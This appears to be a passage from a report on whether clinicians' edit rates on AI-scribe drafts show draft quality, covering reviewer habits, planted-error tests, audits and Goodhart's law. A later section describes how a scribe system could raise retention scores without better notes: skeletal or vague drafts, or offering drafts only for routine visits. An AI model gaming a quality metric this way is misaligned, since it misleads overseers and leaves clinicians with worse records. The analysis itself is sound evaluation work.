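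That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The paper says review time stayed comparable to manual practice, but its evidence is the questionnaire, with no logged times. The average also combines different opinions, since the three physicians rated the time saving at 5.00, 4.00 and 5.38. The 8.3% is also less precise than it looks, because physicians recorded their editing in broad bands, such as "less than 10%".

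Questionnaire answers about time can be badly wrong. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI scribes save more time for high-documenting physicians* describes a study from the University of California, San Francisco, in which 86.5% of physicians felt an AI scribe had reduced their documentation time. The savings physicians perceived had no strong statistical association with the savings researchers measured. The chronic-disease physicians may have saved several minutes per report without noticing, or lost some.

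Zhang and colleagues suggest letting physicians approve a report section by section, and focusing their checks on the parts where the model is least certain. Either change would shorten the review. Selective checking would also make the reading-speed test harder to interpret, because a physician following the hospital's procedure would no longer read every word.

### Flagging drafts signed quickly and unchanged

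Kang and Zhang propose combining review time with retention. They describe "high retention with near-zero review time" as the direct detector of rubber-stamping, and would apply the same check to recommendations from decision-support software. The two figures together are more informative than either alone because they distinguish a clinician who keeps 99% of a long note after four minutes, and may have read it closely, from one who keeps 99% after four seconds and has not.

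Their preprint doesn't test the detector. It gives no threshold for "near-zero", no count of flagged notes and no evidence that flagged notes contain more mistakes.

A direct test of the flag would use drafts with known errors. Suppose clinicians review 200 drafts, each with one wrong dose, and the software flags 50 of the reviews. If the clinicians corrected the dose in 5 of the 50 flagged drafts and 105 of the other 150, they caught 10% of the errors in flagged drafts and 70% in the rest, and the flag would be useful. If the two rates were similar, the flag would only identify people who work fast.

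This test is fair only if the flag allows small edits. Flagging only drafts with 100% retention would exclude every draft in which the clinician had corrected the dose, so the detection rate among flagged drafts would be zero however closely the clinicians had read them.

Even a well-tested flag would miss some failed reviews. Final B would still give the patient the wrong dose, but the clinician who wrote it spent time typing shorthand and kept only 60% of the draft's words, so neither the review time nor the share of words kept would look suspicious.

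## How much of an edit rate is the reviewer's habit

The clinician who wrote Final B may put every note into shorthand, however good the draft is. A habit like this can keep one reviewer's edit rate far above a colleague's for years. Before a hospital uses edit rates to judge its drafts, it needs to know how much of the variation comes from the reviewers.

### Variation between and within reviewers

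Edit rates vary between reviewers because some edit more than others on average. They also vary within each reviewer's work, because some notes need more editing. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that lies between reviewers:

intraclass correlation = variance between reviewers ÷ (variance between reviewers + variance within reviewers)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average. Suppose reviewers' average edit rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each reviewer's notes have a standard deviation of 10 points around that reviewer's average. The variances are 225 and 100, which total 325, so the intraclass correlation is 225 ÷ 325, or 69%. An analyst who guessed a note's edit rate without knowing who edited it would typically be wrong by about 18 points (the square root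 of 325). Knowing the reviewer's usual rate would reduce the typical error to 10 points.

A high value can be good or bad, depending on how researchers group the data. He and colleagues calculated 0.705 from the edits two physicians made to the same summaries. The researchers grouped the results by summary, so a high value meant that the physicians agreed. If researchers group the results by reviewer instead, a high value means that the reviewers differ.

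It also means that a large sample contains less information than its size suggests. Suppose ten reviewers edit 100 notes each. If the 1,000 notes were independent, their average would typically miss the true average for all such reviewers by 0.6 points. With the standard deviations above, it would typically miss by 4.8 points, because the hospital has sampled only ten people's habits. Another 1,000 notes from the same ten people would barely reduce this error, but 1,000 notes from ten new people would reduce it to 3.4 points.

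The intraclass correlation can overstate the effect of editing habits, because reviewers usually work on different drafts. In the Irvine interviews, clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they had changed how they talk so the scribe would capture more. When a patient points, one clinician says aloud, "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm." Others summarise the plan at the end of the visit. These clinicians probably get more complete drafts, so a low edit rate may reflect how they speak rather than how they edit.

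The statistic can also understate the effect of habit, because it misses habits that all the reviewers share. If every doctor deletes the same closing sentence, everyone's edit rate goes up but the variance between reviewers stays about the same.

### When the staff changes

Suppose two reviewers share a clinic's notes. One changes 40% of each draft and the other changes 5%.

| Share of notes handled by the heavier editor | Clinic's average edit rate |
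|---|---|
| One fifth | 12% |
| Half | 22.5% |
| Four fifths | 33% |

The drafts are the same in every row. If the heavier editor handled four fifths of the notes in spring and one fifth in summer, the clinic's edit rate would fall from 33% to 12%, and the vendor could present the drop as an improvement in its software.

The clinic can avoid the problem by giving each reviewer a fixed weight. With equal weights, the average stays at 22.5% however the two divide the work. If their rates fall to 36% and 4%, the average drops to 20%, which reflects a real change in how much they edit. Fixed weights don't help when a reviewer leaves, because the clinic no longer has a rate for that person.

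### The UC Davis pilot

Physicians at the University of California, Davis differed even more than these two invented reviewers. The pilot's 31 volunteers produced 7,545 notes, and the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Taylor and colleagues had individual figures for 960 notes. The median change was 9.0%, counting added words as the vendor's retention formula does. Half of the notes changed by between 2.5% and 21.9%, and physicians left 14.9% of the 960 unedited.

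The published results don't include the intraclass correlation, and the range of averages is not enough to calculate it. Individual physicians produced between 10 and 809 notes, and an average from ten notes can be extreme by chance. Still, the range shows how much one physician could affect the pilot's average. The busiest physician produced 11% of all the notes. If that physician had changed 69.3% of the words and a replacement with the same workload changed 1.9%, the average would fall by about seven points.

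Physicians in the pilot rated some of their own drafts for omissions, inventions, wrongly included material and bias. A draft started with 4 points and lost up to 1 point for each kind of error, depending on how much harm the error could cause. The table covers the specialties with both ratings and edit data, of which ear, nose and throat is the most interesting case.

| Specialty | Physicians | Drafts rated | Lowest rating | Notes with edit data | Median change |
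|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 12 | 182 | 1.80 | 571 | 8.3% |
| Internal medicine | 11 | 115 | 1.40 | 364 | 9.5% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 3 | 26 | 4.00 | 21 | 34.4% |
| Pediatrics | 2 | 18 | 3.00 | 4 | 22.4% |

The ear, nose and throat physicians gave all 26 of their drafts full marks, so they reported no error they thought posed more than a negligible risk. Yet their 21 measured notes had the highest median change of any specialty, about four times that of family practice. They probably rewrote sound drafts to suit their own style.

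That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. There were only three such physicians, and one of them may have written most of the 21 measured notes. Nobody else checked their ratings. Taylor and colleagues also didn't link ratings to edits, so the 26 rated drafts and the 21 measured notes may come from largely different visits.

Ratings also depend on the reviewer's habits. Across the pilot, 68% of rated drafts got full marks. If each ear, nose and throat draft had that same chance, the probability of 26 full marks in a row would be less than 1 in 20,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the result could come from three lenient raters or from three clinics where the scribe worked unusually well.

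Comparing the drafts with the signed notes could help settle the matter. The survey asked physicians whether a draft omitted anything they would have included. If the ear, nose and throat physicians answered accurately, their edits should be mostly deletions and rewording. If they added a lot of clinical detail, their ratings would be too generous.

### Editing profiles at UC Irvine

In March 2026, Cho and colleagues published a larger study of differences between reviewers, using 71,173 note sections by 241 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They used a dictionary of lay expressions and their clinical equivalents, such as "high blood pressure" and "hypertension", to count both kinds of term in each draft and final version. They then sorted the 207 clinicians with more than ten sections into three editing profiles.

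| Profile | Clinicians | Average change in number of lay terms | Sections with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-intensity editors | 28 | −133.2 | 1.7% |
| Moderate editors | 175 | −16.5 | 5.5% |
| Minimal editors | 4 | About 0 | 100% |

The four minimal editors changed almost nothing by this measure. But "no change" seems to mean that the number of terms stayed the same, so the editors may still have corrected doses or dates.

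The analysts set the number of profiles at three before running k-means clustering. The method puts each clinician in the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing. It would have produced three profiles even if Irvine's clinicians had formed a smooth range from light to heavy editors.

The profiles also partly reflect the length of the drafts. The average draft note contained about 108 lay terms, so the high-intensity editors, who removed 133, must have had unusually long drafts. Comparing the percentage of lay terms each clinician removed would have been fairer. The type of section matters too. Clinicians deleted about 19 lay terms from the average patient history but only 3 from the average physical exam, so someone who uses the scribe mainly for histories will look like a heavier editor.

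Cho and colleagues' conclusion that specialty norms don't drive the profiles is too strong. They found no statistically significant difference between specialty groups (p = 0.083), but the median clinician removed 13 lay terms in surgical specialties, 10 in primary care and 7 in medical specialties, and a study can miss a real difference of this size. Groups this broad can also hide differences within them, such as between two kinds of surgeon.

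The researchers attribute the remaining differences to the mix of sections that each specialty uses. But the section counts in their specialty comparison add up to 34,569, exactly the number of patient histories in the study. If the comparison covers only histories, the mix of sections can't explain those differences.

Replacing lay words with clinical ones was a small part of editing. Cho and colleagues found 7,576 cases in which a lay term disappeared from a section and its clinical equivalent appeared. They put this at about 1.2% of all lay-term deletions, although their counts for the four types of section give about 0.7%. Some of these cases are doubtful because the dictionary treats "medication" as a lay term for "drug".

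Clinicians reduced lay terms by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1% when editing, so they mostly shortened the drafts. The profiles probably depend more on how much each clinician likes to cut than on a preference for medical vocabulary.

### Comparing reviewers with their own baseline

The simplest remedy is to compare each reviewer's edit rate with their own earlier rate. Suppose that after a software update, one of the clinic's two reviewers goes from 40% to 44% and the other from 5% to 9%. Both rates have risen by four points, regardless of who handled more notes.

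Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, used this approach to study editing time in 14 emergency departments run by Inova Health System in Virginia. When they compared all the notes, clinicians spent 22 fewer seconds editing each AI-assisted note than each conventional one. When they compared 164 clinicians with themselves, the median difference was 0.17 minutes (about 10 seconds) more editing time for AI-assisted notes, which was not statistically significant.

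The second comparison removes the effect of fast editors using the scribe more often than slow ones. But its 95% confidence interval ran from one minute saved to a minute and a half lost, so it doesn't rule out a saving of 22 seconds. It also can't remove the effect of clinicians choosing when to use the scribe. The typical user turned it on for only 16% of notes, possibly the ones that suited it best.

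Comparing a reviewer's edit rate with their own baseline does not help if they have always behaved the same way. Each of Irvine's four minimal editors would look normal in any month when they again changed nothing, whether or not they had ever checked a draft. A baseline that is updated with the latest months can also hide a gradual decline, because a reviewer who edits slightly less each month never departs far from it. A baseline from a fixed starting period avoids this, but the first months with a new tool may not be typical.

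### Mixed models

A *mixed model* estimates the reviewers' habits and the effect of the software at the same time:

edit rate = overall average + effect of the software version + reviewer's usual difference from the average + remaining variation

The model also allows for how little is known about a reviewer with few notes. With the same standard deviations of 15 and 10 points and an overall average of 20%, if a new reviewer changes 60% of a single note, the model estimates their usual rate at 48%, because that note may be unusual. After ten notes averaging 60%, the estimate rises to 58%. Ordinary versions of the model fit edit rates imperfectly, since many notes have no edits and a few are almost completely rewritten.

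The model can separate a product from its users only if some people use more than one product, or if it assumes that the groups of users are otherwise alike. For example, the University of California study *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* compared drafts from two vendors. In sections where clinicians changed hedging terms, the average shift towards uncertainty was 0.34 points for one vendor's drafts and 0.20 for the other's, a significant difference. The comparison didn't adjust for who the clinicians were, so the second vendor's software may hedge more appropriately, or its users may be less inclined to hedge.

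Adding specialty to the model makes it fairer to a psychiatrist whose notes need more detail, but it can also hide poor reviewing. If all the dermatologists at a hospital sign without reading, the model will count a low edit rate as normal for dermatology.

### Giving several reviewers the same draft

The best way to separate the reviewer's effect on the edit rate from the draft's is to have several people edit the same drafts. In this invented example, Draft X is accurate and Draft Y contains a wrong dose and several omissions.

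| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft X | 38% | 4% | 12% | 18% |
| Draft Y | 50% | 16% | 24% | 30% |

Every reviewer changes 12 percentage points more of Draft Y than of Draft X, which is good evidence that Draft Y needed more work. But in ordinary use, Reviewer 1 might get only Draft X and Reviewer 2 only Draft Y. Draft X, which is accurate, would then have an edit rate of 38%, and Draft Y, which is faulty, would have a rate of 16%.

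Experts write very differently about the same case. When Seegmiller and colleagues scored one expert's reply to a patient as if it were the draft for another's, the average edit-F1 was 0.24, which they interpret as a 24% reduction in editing. The best language model scored 0.26 on messages of this kind. An expert may therefore still edit a draft extensively even if it matches their own reply as closely as a colleague's would.

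These experts wrote their replies independently, so the result probably exaggerates how much they would disagree when editing. Doctors may keep a colleague's good sentence even if they would never have thought to write it themselves.

Shared drafts are also expensive and somewhat artificial. Only one reviewer was at the visit, so the others can't add what the patient showed that doctor or correct a fact that was never recorded. Giving everyone the recording and the chart reduces this gap. A hospital could share a few dozen drafts a year and use the results to check its mixed model. However, reviewers who know that colleagues are editing the same draft may take more care than usual.

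### When a habit protects the patient

All these methods subtract a reviewer's usual edits, but some of those edits make the note safer. Several Irvine clinicians regularly add "pertinent negatives", which are symptoms or conditions whose absence helps rule out a diagnosis. They told Guo and colleagues that they had asked about these during the visit but the draft left them out. Others correct who said what, after drafts attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. A clinician who checks every note for such mistakes may have a consistently high edit rate, which a mixed model would attribute to the clinician.

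The same habit can also be dangerous. A doctor who adds "no history of cancer" to every note will eventually add it for a patient who wasn't asked. If the doctor asks the question aloud, a hospital can use the recordings to tell which patients were asked. It could take each reviewer's most frequent additions and check twenty examples of each against the recordings. Jeong and colleagues' label for personal edits can't replace this check, because it describes whose preference an edit reflects, not whether the edit is right.

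Hedging is harder to judge. In the University of California study, clinicians' rewording introduced hedging where there had been none in 7.65% of all sections and removed it entirely in 4.99%. The shift towards uncertainty was about the same in primary care and specialty care, which suggests the habit is widespread. Adding "possibly" when the evidence is uncertain can stop the next doctor from treating a guess as a diagnosis, but if a doctor adds it to every diagnosis, colleagues can no longer tell which ones are in doubt.

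Clinicians sometimes disagree about what is safe. Seegmiller and colleagues' experts rarely agreed on when to include a contingency plan, such as telling a patient to call if they feel dizzy. Some clinicians thought these plans burdened patients more than they helped. Until a hospital decides which messages need such advice, it can't tell whether a doctor who always adds it is correcting an omission or following a personal preference.

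## Why a low edit rate cannot show that a draft was checked

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong and a reviewer who never looks both leave the draft unchanged. Adjusting for each reviewer's habits doesn't distinguish the two. A hospital with a low edit rate still has to find out whether its drafts contain few errors or its reviewers miss them.

Vendors use edits as a sign of quality. Abridge monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments after it releases a model, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). But a clinician who doesn't notice a wrong dose won't correct it, give the note a lower rating or comment on the error. Abridge also tests new versions of its software against old ones, which could reveal such errors if the people judging the notes check them against the visit.

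### The missing premise

The argument from few edits to good drafts goes like this:

1. Reviewers changed few drafts.
2. Reviewers correct the errors in the drafts they review.
3. Therefore, few drafts contained errors.

A hospital can measure how many drafts reviewers changed by comparing the drafts with the final versions. It usually assumes that reviewers correct errors, but the comparison can't confirm this, because missed errors and correct sentences both appear as unchanged text. A low edit rate therefore doesn't show that anyone checked the drafts.

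A low edit rate is weak evidence that a hospital's reviewers checked drafts carefully. Careful reviewers make many edits when drafts are poor, so the hospital would first need to know that its drafts were good, and the low edit rate may be its only evidence of that.

### A model with three unknowns

A simple model shows how much the edit rate leaves undetermined. Let *p* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers detect, and *s* the share of drafts that reviewers edit for style. Assume that each faulty draft has one error and that style edits are independent of errors and corrections.

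Reviewers correct an error in a share *pd* of drafts, so they leave 1 − *pd* without a correction. They also leave 1 − *s* of those without a style edit. Therefore:

unedited share = (1 − pd)(1 − s)

share of final versions with a retained error = p(1 − d)

The table applies both formulas to two invented hospitals.

| | Hospital with good drafts and thorough reviewers | Hospital with poor drafts and inattentive reviewers |
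|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error (*p*) | 5% | 50% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 100% | 10% |
| Unedited share if nobody edits for style | 95% | 95% |
| Unedited share if reviewers edit 40% of drafts for style | 57% | 57% |
| Final versions with a retained error | 0% | 45% |

Reviewers at both hospitals correct an error in 5 of every 100 drafts, so the two hospitals have the same share of unedited drafts. At the hospital with poor drafts, 47% of the unedited drafts contain an error. Even if a hospital knows that nobody edits for style, an unedited share of 95% could occur with any share of drafts containing errors, from 5% to 100%.

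Tracking the edit rate over time doesn't solve the problem, because the rate can fall either when drafts improve or when reviewers catch fewer errors. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error, reviewers catch half of the errors, and nobody edits for style. Then 90% of drafts go unedited, and 10% of final versions contain an error. If a software update halves the number of faulty drafts, 95% go unedited, and 5% of final versions contain an error. If reviewers instead become complacent and catch only a quarter of the errors, 95% also go unedited, but 15% of final versions contain an error.

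If 95% of the hospital's drafts go unedited, reviewers corrected errors in at most 5% of drafts, so the hospital can't have both very poor drafts and thorough reviewers. If it learns from another source that reviewers catch at least half of all errors, then at most 10% of its drafts had errors and at most 5% of its final versions still do.

The model's assumption about style edits is probably wrong. Clinicians who faced more billing and legal scrutiny told Guo and colleagues that they put more effort into both correcting errors and rewriting drafts to suit their specialty. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error. Half the drafts go to reviewers who catch 90% of errors and restyle 60% of drafts, and the other half go to reviewers who catch 10% of errors and restyle nothing. Together they leave 65% of drafts unedited, close to the 63% that the model gives for the average reviewer, and in both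 cases 10% of all drafts still contain an error after review. But 14% of the unedited drafts contain an error, compared with 11% in the model, because most unedited drafts come from the reviewers who miss the most errors.

### How many errors reviewers catch

In a simulation described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how well 20 primary care physicians detected errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

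At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least 20% must have edited it and left the error in, as the reviewer did in Final B. An analyst who assumed that everyone who edited a faulty draft had caught the error would estimate a detection rate of 55% to 65%, but the actual rate was at most 35%.

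The physicians' opinions of the drafts were no better a guide. In a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Twenty physicians and four errors are too few to establish a detection rate for medicine in general. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians may have taken less care than usual, and they couldn't draw on memories of a real visit. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and Biro and colleagues suggest that reviewers become less vigilant when most drafts are correct. Physicians might therefore catch an even smaller share of errors in a clinic where errors are rare.

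Reviewers have done much better in other studies. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports on an audit of 50 drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who used that draft removed the false details, and the least experienced left them in. In a study cited by *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, reviewers corrected about seven in eight of the faulty ones. A wrongly transcribed word often makes no sense in its sentence, so it is easier to spot than a plausible wrong dose.

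*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects several other detection rates. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone, and their individual detection rates ranged from 42% to 92%.

These differences greatly affect what a hospital can conclude from its edits. Suppose reviewers correct an error in 5% of drafts. If they catch 25% of errors, 15% of final versions still contain one, compared with fewer than 1% if they catch 88%. A hospital can't safely assume that its detection rate matches one from a study of other reviewers and other documents.

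Lawyers face the same uncertainty. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted legal drafting, calls the rate at which reviewers catch incorrect output the most critical rate. It argues that a lawyer can check a suspicious citation against a database, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. However, a lawyer who already knows the precedent could notice that it is missing without redoing the research. The physicians in the simulation also caught omissions about as often as other errors, according to Fox and colleagues, possibly because they could compare each draft with the patient's message. But a lawyer who doesn't know the precedent could read the whole draft, change nothing and still file an incomplete argument.

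### When edits don't improve the text

A low edit rate doesn't show that drafts are good, but a high one might at least show that reviewers are improving them. The best test of this is the Google study *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, published in July 2025. In 60 scenarios with patient actors, the AI system, g-AMIE, drafted a note and a message that gave a diagnosis and next steps. The overseeing physicians edited both, and a separate group of physicians rated the original and edited versions.

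The overseeing physicians edited often, and believed that 40% of the sections needed a clinically significant edit, counting both the drafts by the AI, g-AMIE, and those by human clinicians who did the same task. But the independent raters found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, after the edits. Edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in 6.7% of scenarios and worse in 21.7%. In 43.3% of cases, the raters judged that physicians had not edited the patient message appropriately.

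Edits improved the diagnosis more often when human clinicians had written the drafts, in 20% of scenarios for drafts by primary care physicians and 16.7% for drafts by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The AI's diagnoses were already better before editing, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. The Google researchers acknowledge that this may be regression towards the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

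The study doesn't show that the edits were useless. The physicians consistently removed invented details, and their edits improved the AI's recommendations for follow-up. Many other edits only shortened wordy notes, which wouldn't affect a rating of the diagnosis. The editors and raters may also have had clinics with different tests in mind, and a study of 60 scenarios could easily miss a modest benefit.

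What the study does undermine is the use of edits as evidence of improvement, even when reviewers themselves call the edits clinically significant. A reviewer can introduce an error into a correct draft, which the model above leaves out. If reviewers do this to a share *h* of correct drafts, the share of faulty final versions becomes:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)h

Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error, and reviewers fix half of those but introduce an error into 5% of the error-free drafts. They edit 9.5% of drafts, yet the share with an error falls only from 10% to 9.5%.

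### Planting known errors

A hospital can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many they correct. Researchers already test automated checkers this way. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 15 scientific papers with 90 inserted mistakes.

Suppose a hospital plants 40 errors and its reviewers correct 12, so the detection rate is 30%. Human coders also find that reviewers corrected a genuine error in 3% of ordinary drafts. The model's remaining unknowns follow:

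share of drafts with an error = correction rate ÷ detection rate = 3% ÷ 0.30 = 10%

share of final versions with a retained error = 10% − 3% = 7%

The correction rate has to exclude other edits. If reviewers also edit 40% of drafts for style, they change about 42% of drafts in total. Dividing 42% by 0.30 would give an error rate of 140%, which is impossible. Separating corrections from other edits requires the recordings and the coding described earlier, at least for a sample.

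Planting 40 errors gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of the 40, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 45%, which would put retained errors between 4% and 14%. If they catch 120 of 400, the range for retained errors narrows to between about 6% and 9%, assuming the 3% is exact.

The hospital also needs to decide what counts as catching an error. A reviewer who deletes half of every draft to save space will remove about half of the planted errors without noticing them. Fox and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a detection rate without the false-alarm rate. The hospital can measure false alarms in editing by checking how often reviewers change or delete correct versions of the same sentences. If reviewers remove 50% of the wrong sentences and 48% of the correct ones, they are barely detecting errors.

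Planting an omission is harder than planting a wrong dose. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and 44% of the attempts failed a check by AI models, usually because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. If a hospital deletes an allergy from the patient's history but leaves it in the plan, a reviewer who changes nothing may have noticed it there. Someone should check each altered draft before reviewers see it.

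### Whether planted errors are realistic and safe

A planted error may be easier to see than a natural one. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, told TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that AI scribes' mistakes are often subtle. When one of her patients said she could try to eat more meat, the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian, an error that a tester might never think to plant.

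If natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones, the calculation will make the final versions look safer than they are. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of planted errors but only 15% of natural ones, and they correct errors in 3% of drafts. The calculation would estimate that 7% of final versions still contain an error, but the true figure would be 17%, because 20% of the drafts were faulty. Hospitals can reduce this bias by planting copies of errors that auditors have found in real drafts, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. They should also report omissions, wrong doses and other kinds of error separately, since an average can look acceptable even if reviewers never catch one kind.

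The safety objection is more serious. A wrong dose planted in a live note could reach the patient if the reviewer misses it, so the software would have to remove it before anyone could sign or act on the note. Axon has a similar safeguard for the sentences about squirrels it plants in police reports, but an absurd sentence in a police report does no harm before it is removed. A doctor might read the planted dose in a draft note and prescribe it in another part of the record system before signing the note.

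Hospitals should therefore test reviewers on drafts from simulated or past visits, outside the live record. However, people who know they are being tested may read more carefully. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) provides some evidence for this, though its reviewers were AI systems. When the experimenters truthfully told the reviewer that errors were more common, it checked more lines. In a separate test on drafts with planted errors, it caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. If people behave similarly, an announced test with many errors will overstate the share they catch in routine work.

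Mixing the test drafts into a normal shift and planting few errors would make the test more realistic but slower. With one error in every 50 test drafts, planting 40 errors takes 2,000 drafts.

### Auditing the final versions

An independent audit can estimate retained errors directly, without planting any. Auditors check a random sample of final versions against the recording and the chart. If they also check the matching drafts, they can calculate the detection rate. Suppose 20 of 200 drafts contain an error, and 14 of those errors remain in the final versions. Then 10% of drafts and 7% of final versions contain errors, and reviewers caught 30% of the errors.

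Reviewers can't audit their own work, because they can't report errors they missed. This limits the study by Taylor and colleagues, who asked physicians at Davis to rate their own drafts.

Checking the 200 final versions against recordings would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes each. A hospital that can't spare that time could check only the versions that reviewers left unedited. This would directly test whether unedited drafts were good, but it would miss errors that remain in edited drafts.

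Audits of AI-assisted notes have mostly examined drafts, and no audit published in 2026 appears to compare signed notes with recordings. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter to a medical informatics journal, call for studies that follow errors from the visit to the draft, the signed note and later records. Errors do seem to survive review. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, found wrong drug names and diagnoses from AI scribes, but these examples don't show how often errors survive review.

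An audit's result also depends on what the auditors count as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 565 drafts from three commercial scribes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the drafts. AI models did the checking and were told to reject any supposed error they could reasonably defend. When the researchers rechecked a sample of the supposed errors, they confirmed 9.3% under these strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes had a failure.

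A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 failures that the strict audit confirmed. The physician also thought that all nine errors the audit rejected in the same test were genuine, which suggests that the strict standard misses some real problems. A hospital should therefore apply one written standard to drafts and final versions, and keep it the same from year to year.

Hospitals might want to save money by having a language model do the audit, but the model needs testing too. Fox and colleagues' two best methods for detecting omissions flagged only 24.6% and 36.9% of notes from which the researchers had removed a fact. A model that missed so many errors would report few retained errors even if there were many.

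### Two reviewers for the same draft

Hospitals can also estimate missed errors by giving the same drafts to two reviewers who work separately. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose Reviewer A corrects 12 errors and Reviewer B corrects 10, including 4 that A also corrected. A caught 4 of the 10 errors B found, which suggests that A catches 40% of errors. If A's 12 errors are 40% of the total, the drafts contain 30 errors. Together the reviewers found 18, so they missed an estimated 12.

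To count the errors that both reviewers catch, both have to start from the original draft. When a senior doctor signs a junior doctor's edited version, the senior doctor never sees the errors the junior has already corrected.

The calculation also assumes that the errors Reviewer A misses are no harder for Reviewer B to find than the others. But both may miss the same subtle errors. Suppose the drafts contain another 20 omissions that neither reviewer could recognise. The true total is then 50 errors and Reviewer A caught only 24% of them, but the calculation still gives a total of 30 and a catch rate of 40%.

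AI reviewers have this kind of shared blind spot. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Human reviewers may have different blind spots, but a hospital can test whether they also miss omissions by removing necessary information from some of the drafts that both reviewers receive.

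## What happens when edit rates become targets or training data

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that stops being reliable when it becomes a target. Edit rates are a likely example. In the 2022 test on mock consultations, doctors tended to edit a draft more when it contained more incorrect statements, but nobody in that test stood to gain from a low edit rate. If a hospital pays a scribe company more when clinicians edit less, the company can lower the edit rate by writing better drafts. It can also lower the rate without improving the documents, by changing the drafts in other ways, choosing which drafts clinicians see, or discouraging clinicians from editing.

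### Lowering the edit rate without improving the documents

Suppose a visit needs a 400-word note. One scribe drafts 100 words, and the clinician keeps them all and adds 300. Another scribe drafts 400 words, and the clinician replaces 60 of them.

| | Skeleton | Full draft |
|---|---|---|
| Words drafted | 100 | 400 |
| Words kept | 100 | 340 |
| Words the clinician writes | 300 | 60 |
| Retention ratio | 100% | 85% |
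| System-authored share | 25% | 85% |

The skeleton scores higher on retention than the full draft, even though the clinician has to write five times as much. The Davis pilot's formula counts added words as edits, so it scores the skeleton at 25% and the full draft at 85%. But padding drafts with boilerplate raises the score under either formula.

Drafts can also become vaguer, because vague sentences give reviewers less to correct. For example, "Adjust blood pressure medication as discussed" can't contain a wrong dose because it doesn't give one. A clinician who adds the drug and dose leaves every drafted word in place. If a clinician in a hurry signs the sentence unchanged, the next doctor can't tell from the note what the patient should be taking.

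A company can raise its retention score without improving its drafts by offering them only for routine visits. Suppose clinicians keep 98% of the text in drafts for 700 routine visits and 80% in drafts of the same length for 300 complicated visits. Overall retention is 92.6%. If the software stops offering drafts for the complicated visits, retention rises to 98%, but clinicians have to write 300 more notes themselves.

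The reviewer's behaviour can change too. A hospital might require a written reason for every edit, or publish a ranking of the clinicians who edit most. Either would probably reduce stylistic edits, but tired clinicians might also let a small error through to avoid the extra step. A target can also make reviewers edit more, as with the police setting that requires officers to change a minimum share of the draft.

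Some of this is well documented. In Melbourne, clinicians kept 95% of the drafted words but added thousands of their own, much as they would with a skeletal draft. Knowtex bases each draft partly on the last signed note, and published scores often leave out drafts that clinicians rejected. One company has built an edit-rate rule into its police product. None of these cases shows that anyone degraded drafts, withheld difficult ones or obstructed editing to improve a score. Those are predictions based on the incentives, and the Melbourne scribe may simply have missed things. Knowtex says that clinicians saw every draft, which would rule out withholding as an explanation for its 97.99% score.

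### How edits become training data

An edit rate can also become a target inside the software, when a company trains its model on clinicians' edits. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on selected examples. Each example pairs a source, such as the transcript of a visit, with the final version. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log p(final version | source)

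Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the final version given the source. The model therefore becomes more likely to write whatever the clinician signed.

Another method uses *preference pairs*, in which the final version is the better text and the draft the worse one. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares how much training has changed the probability of each:

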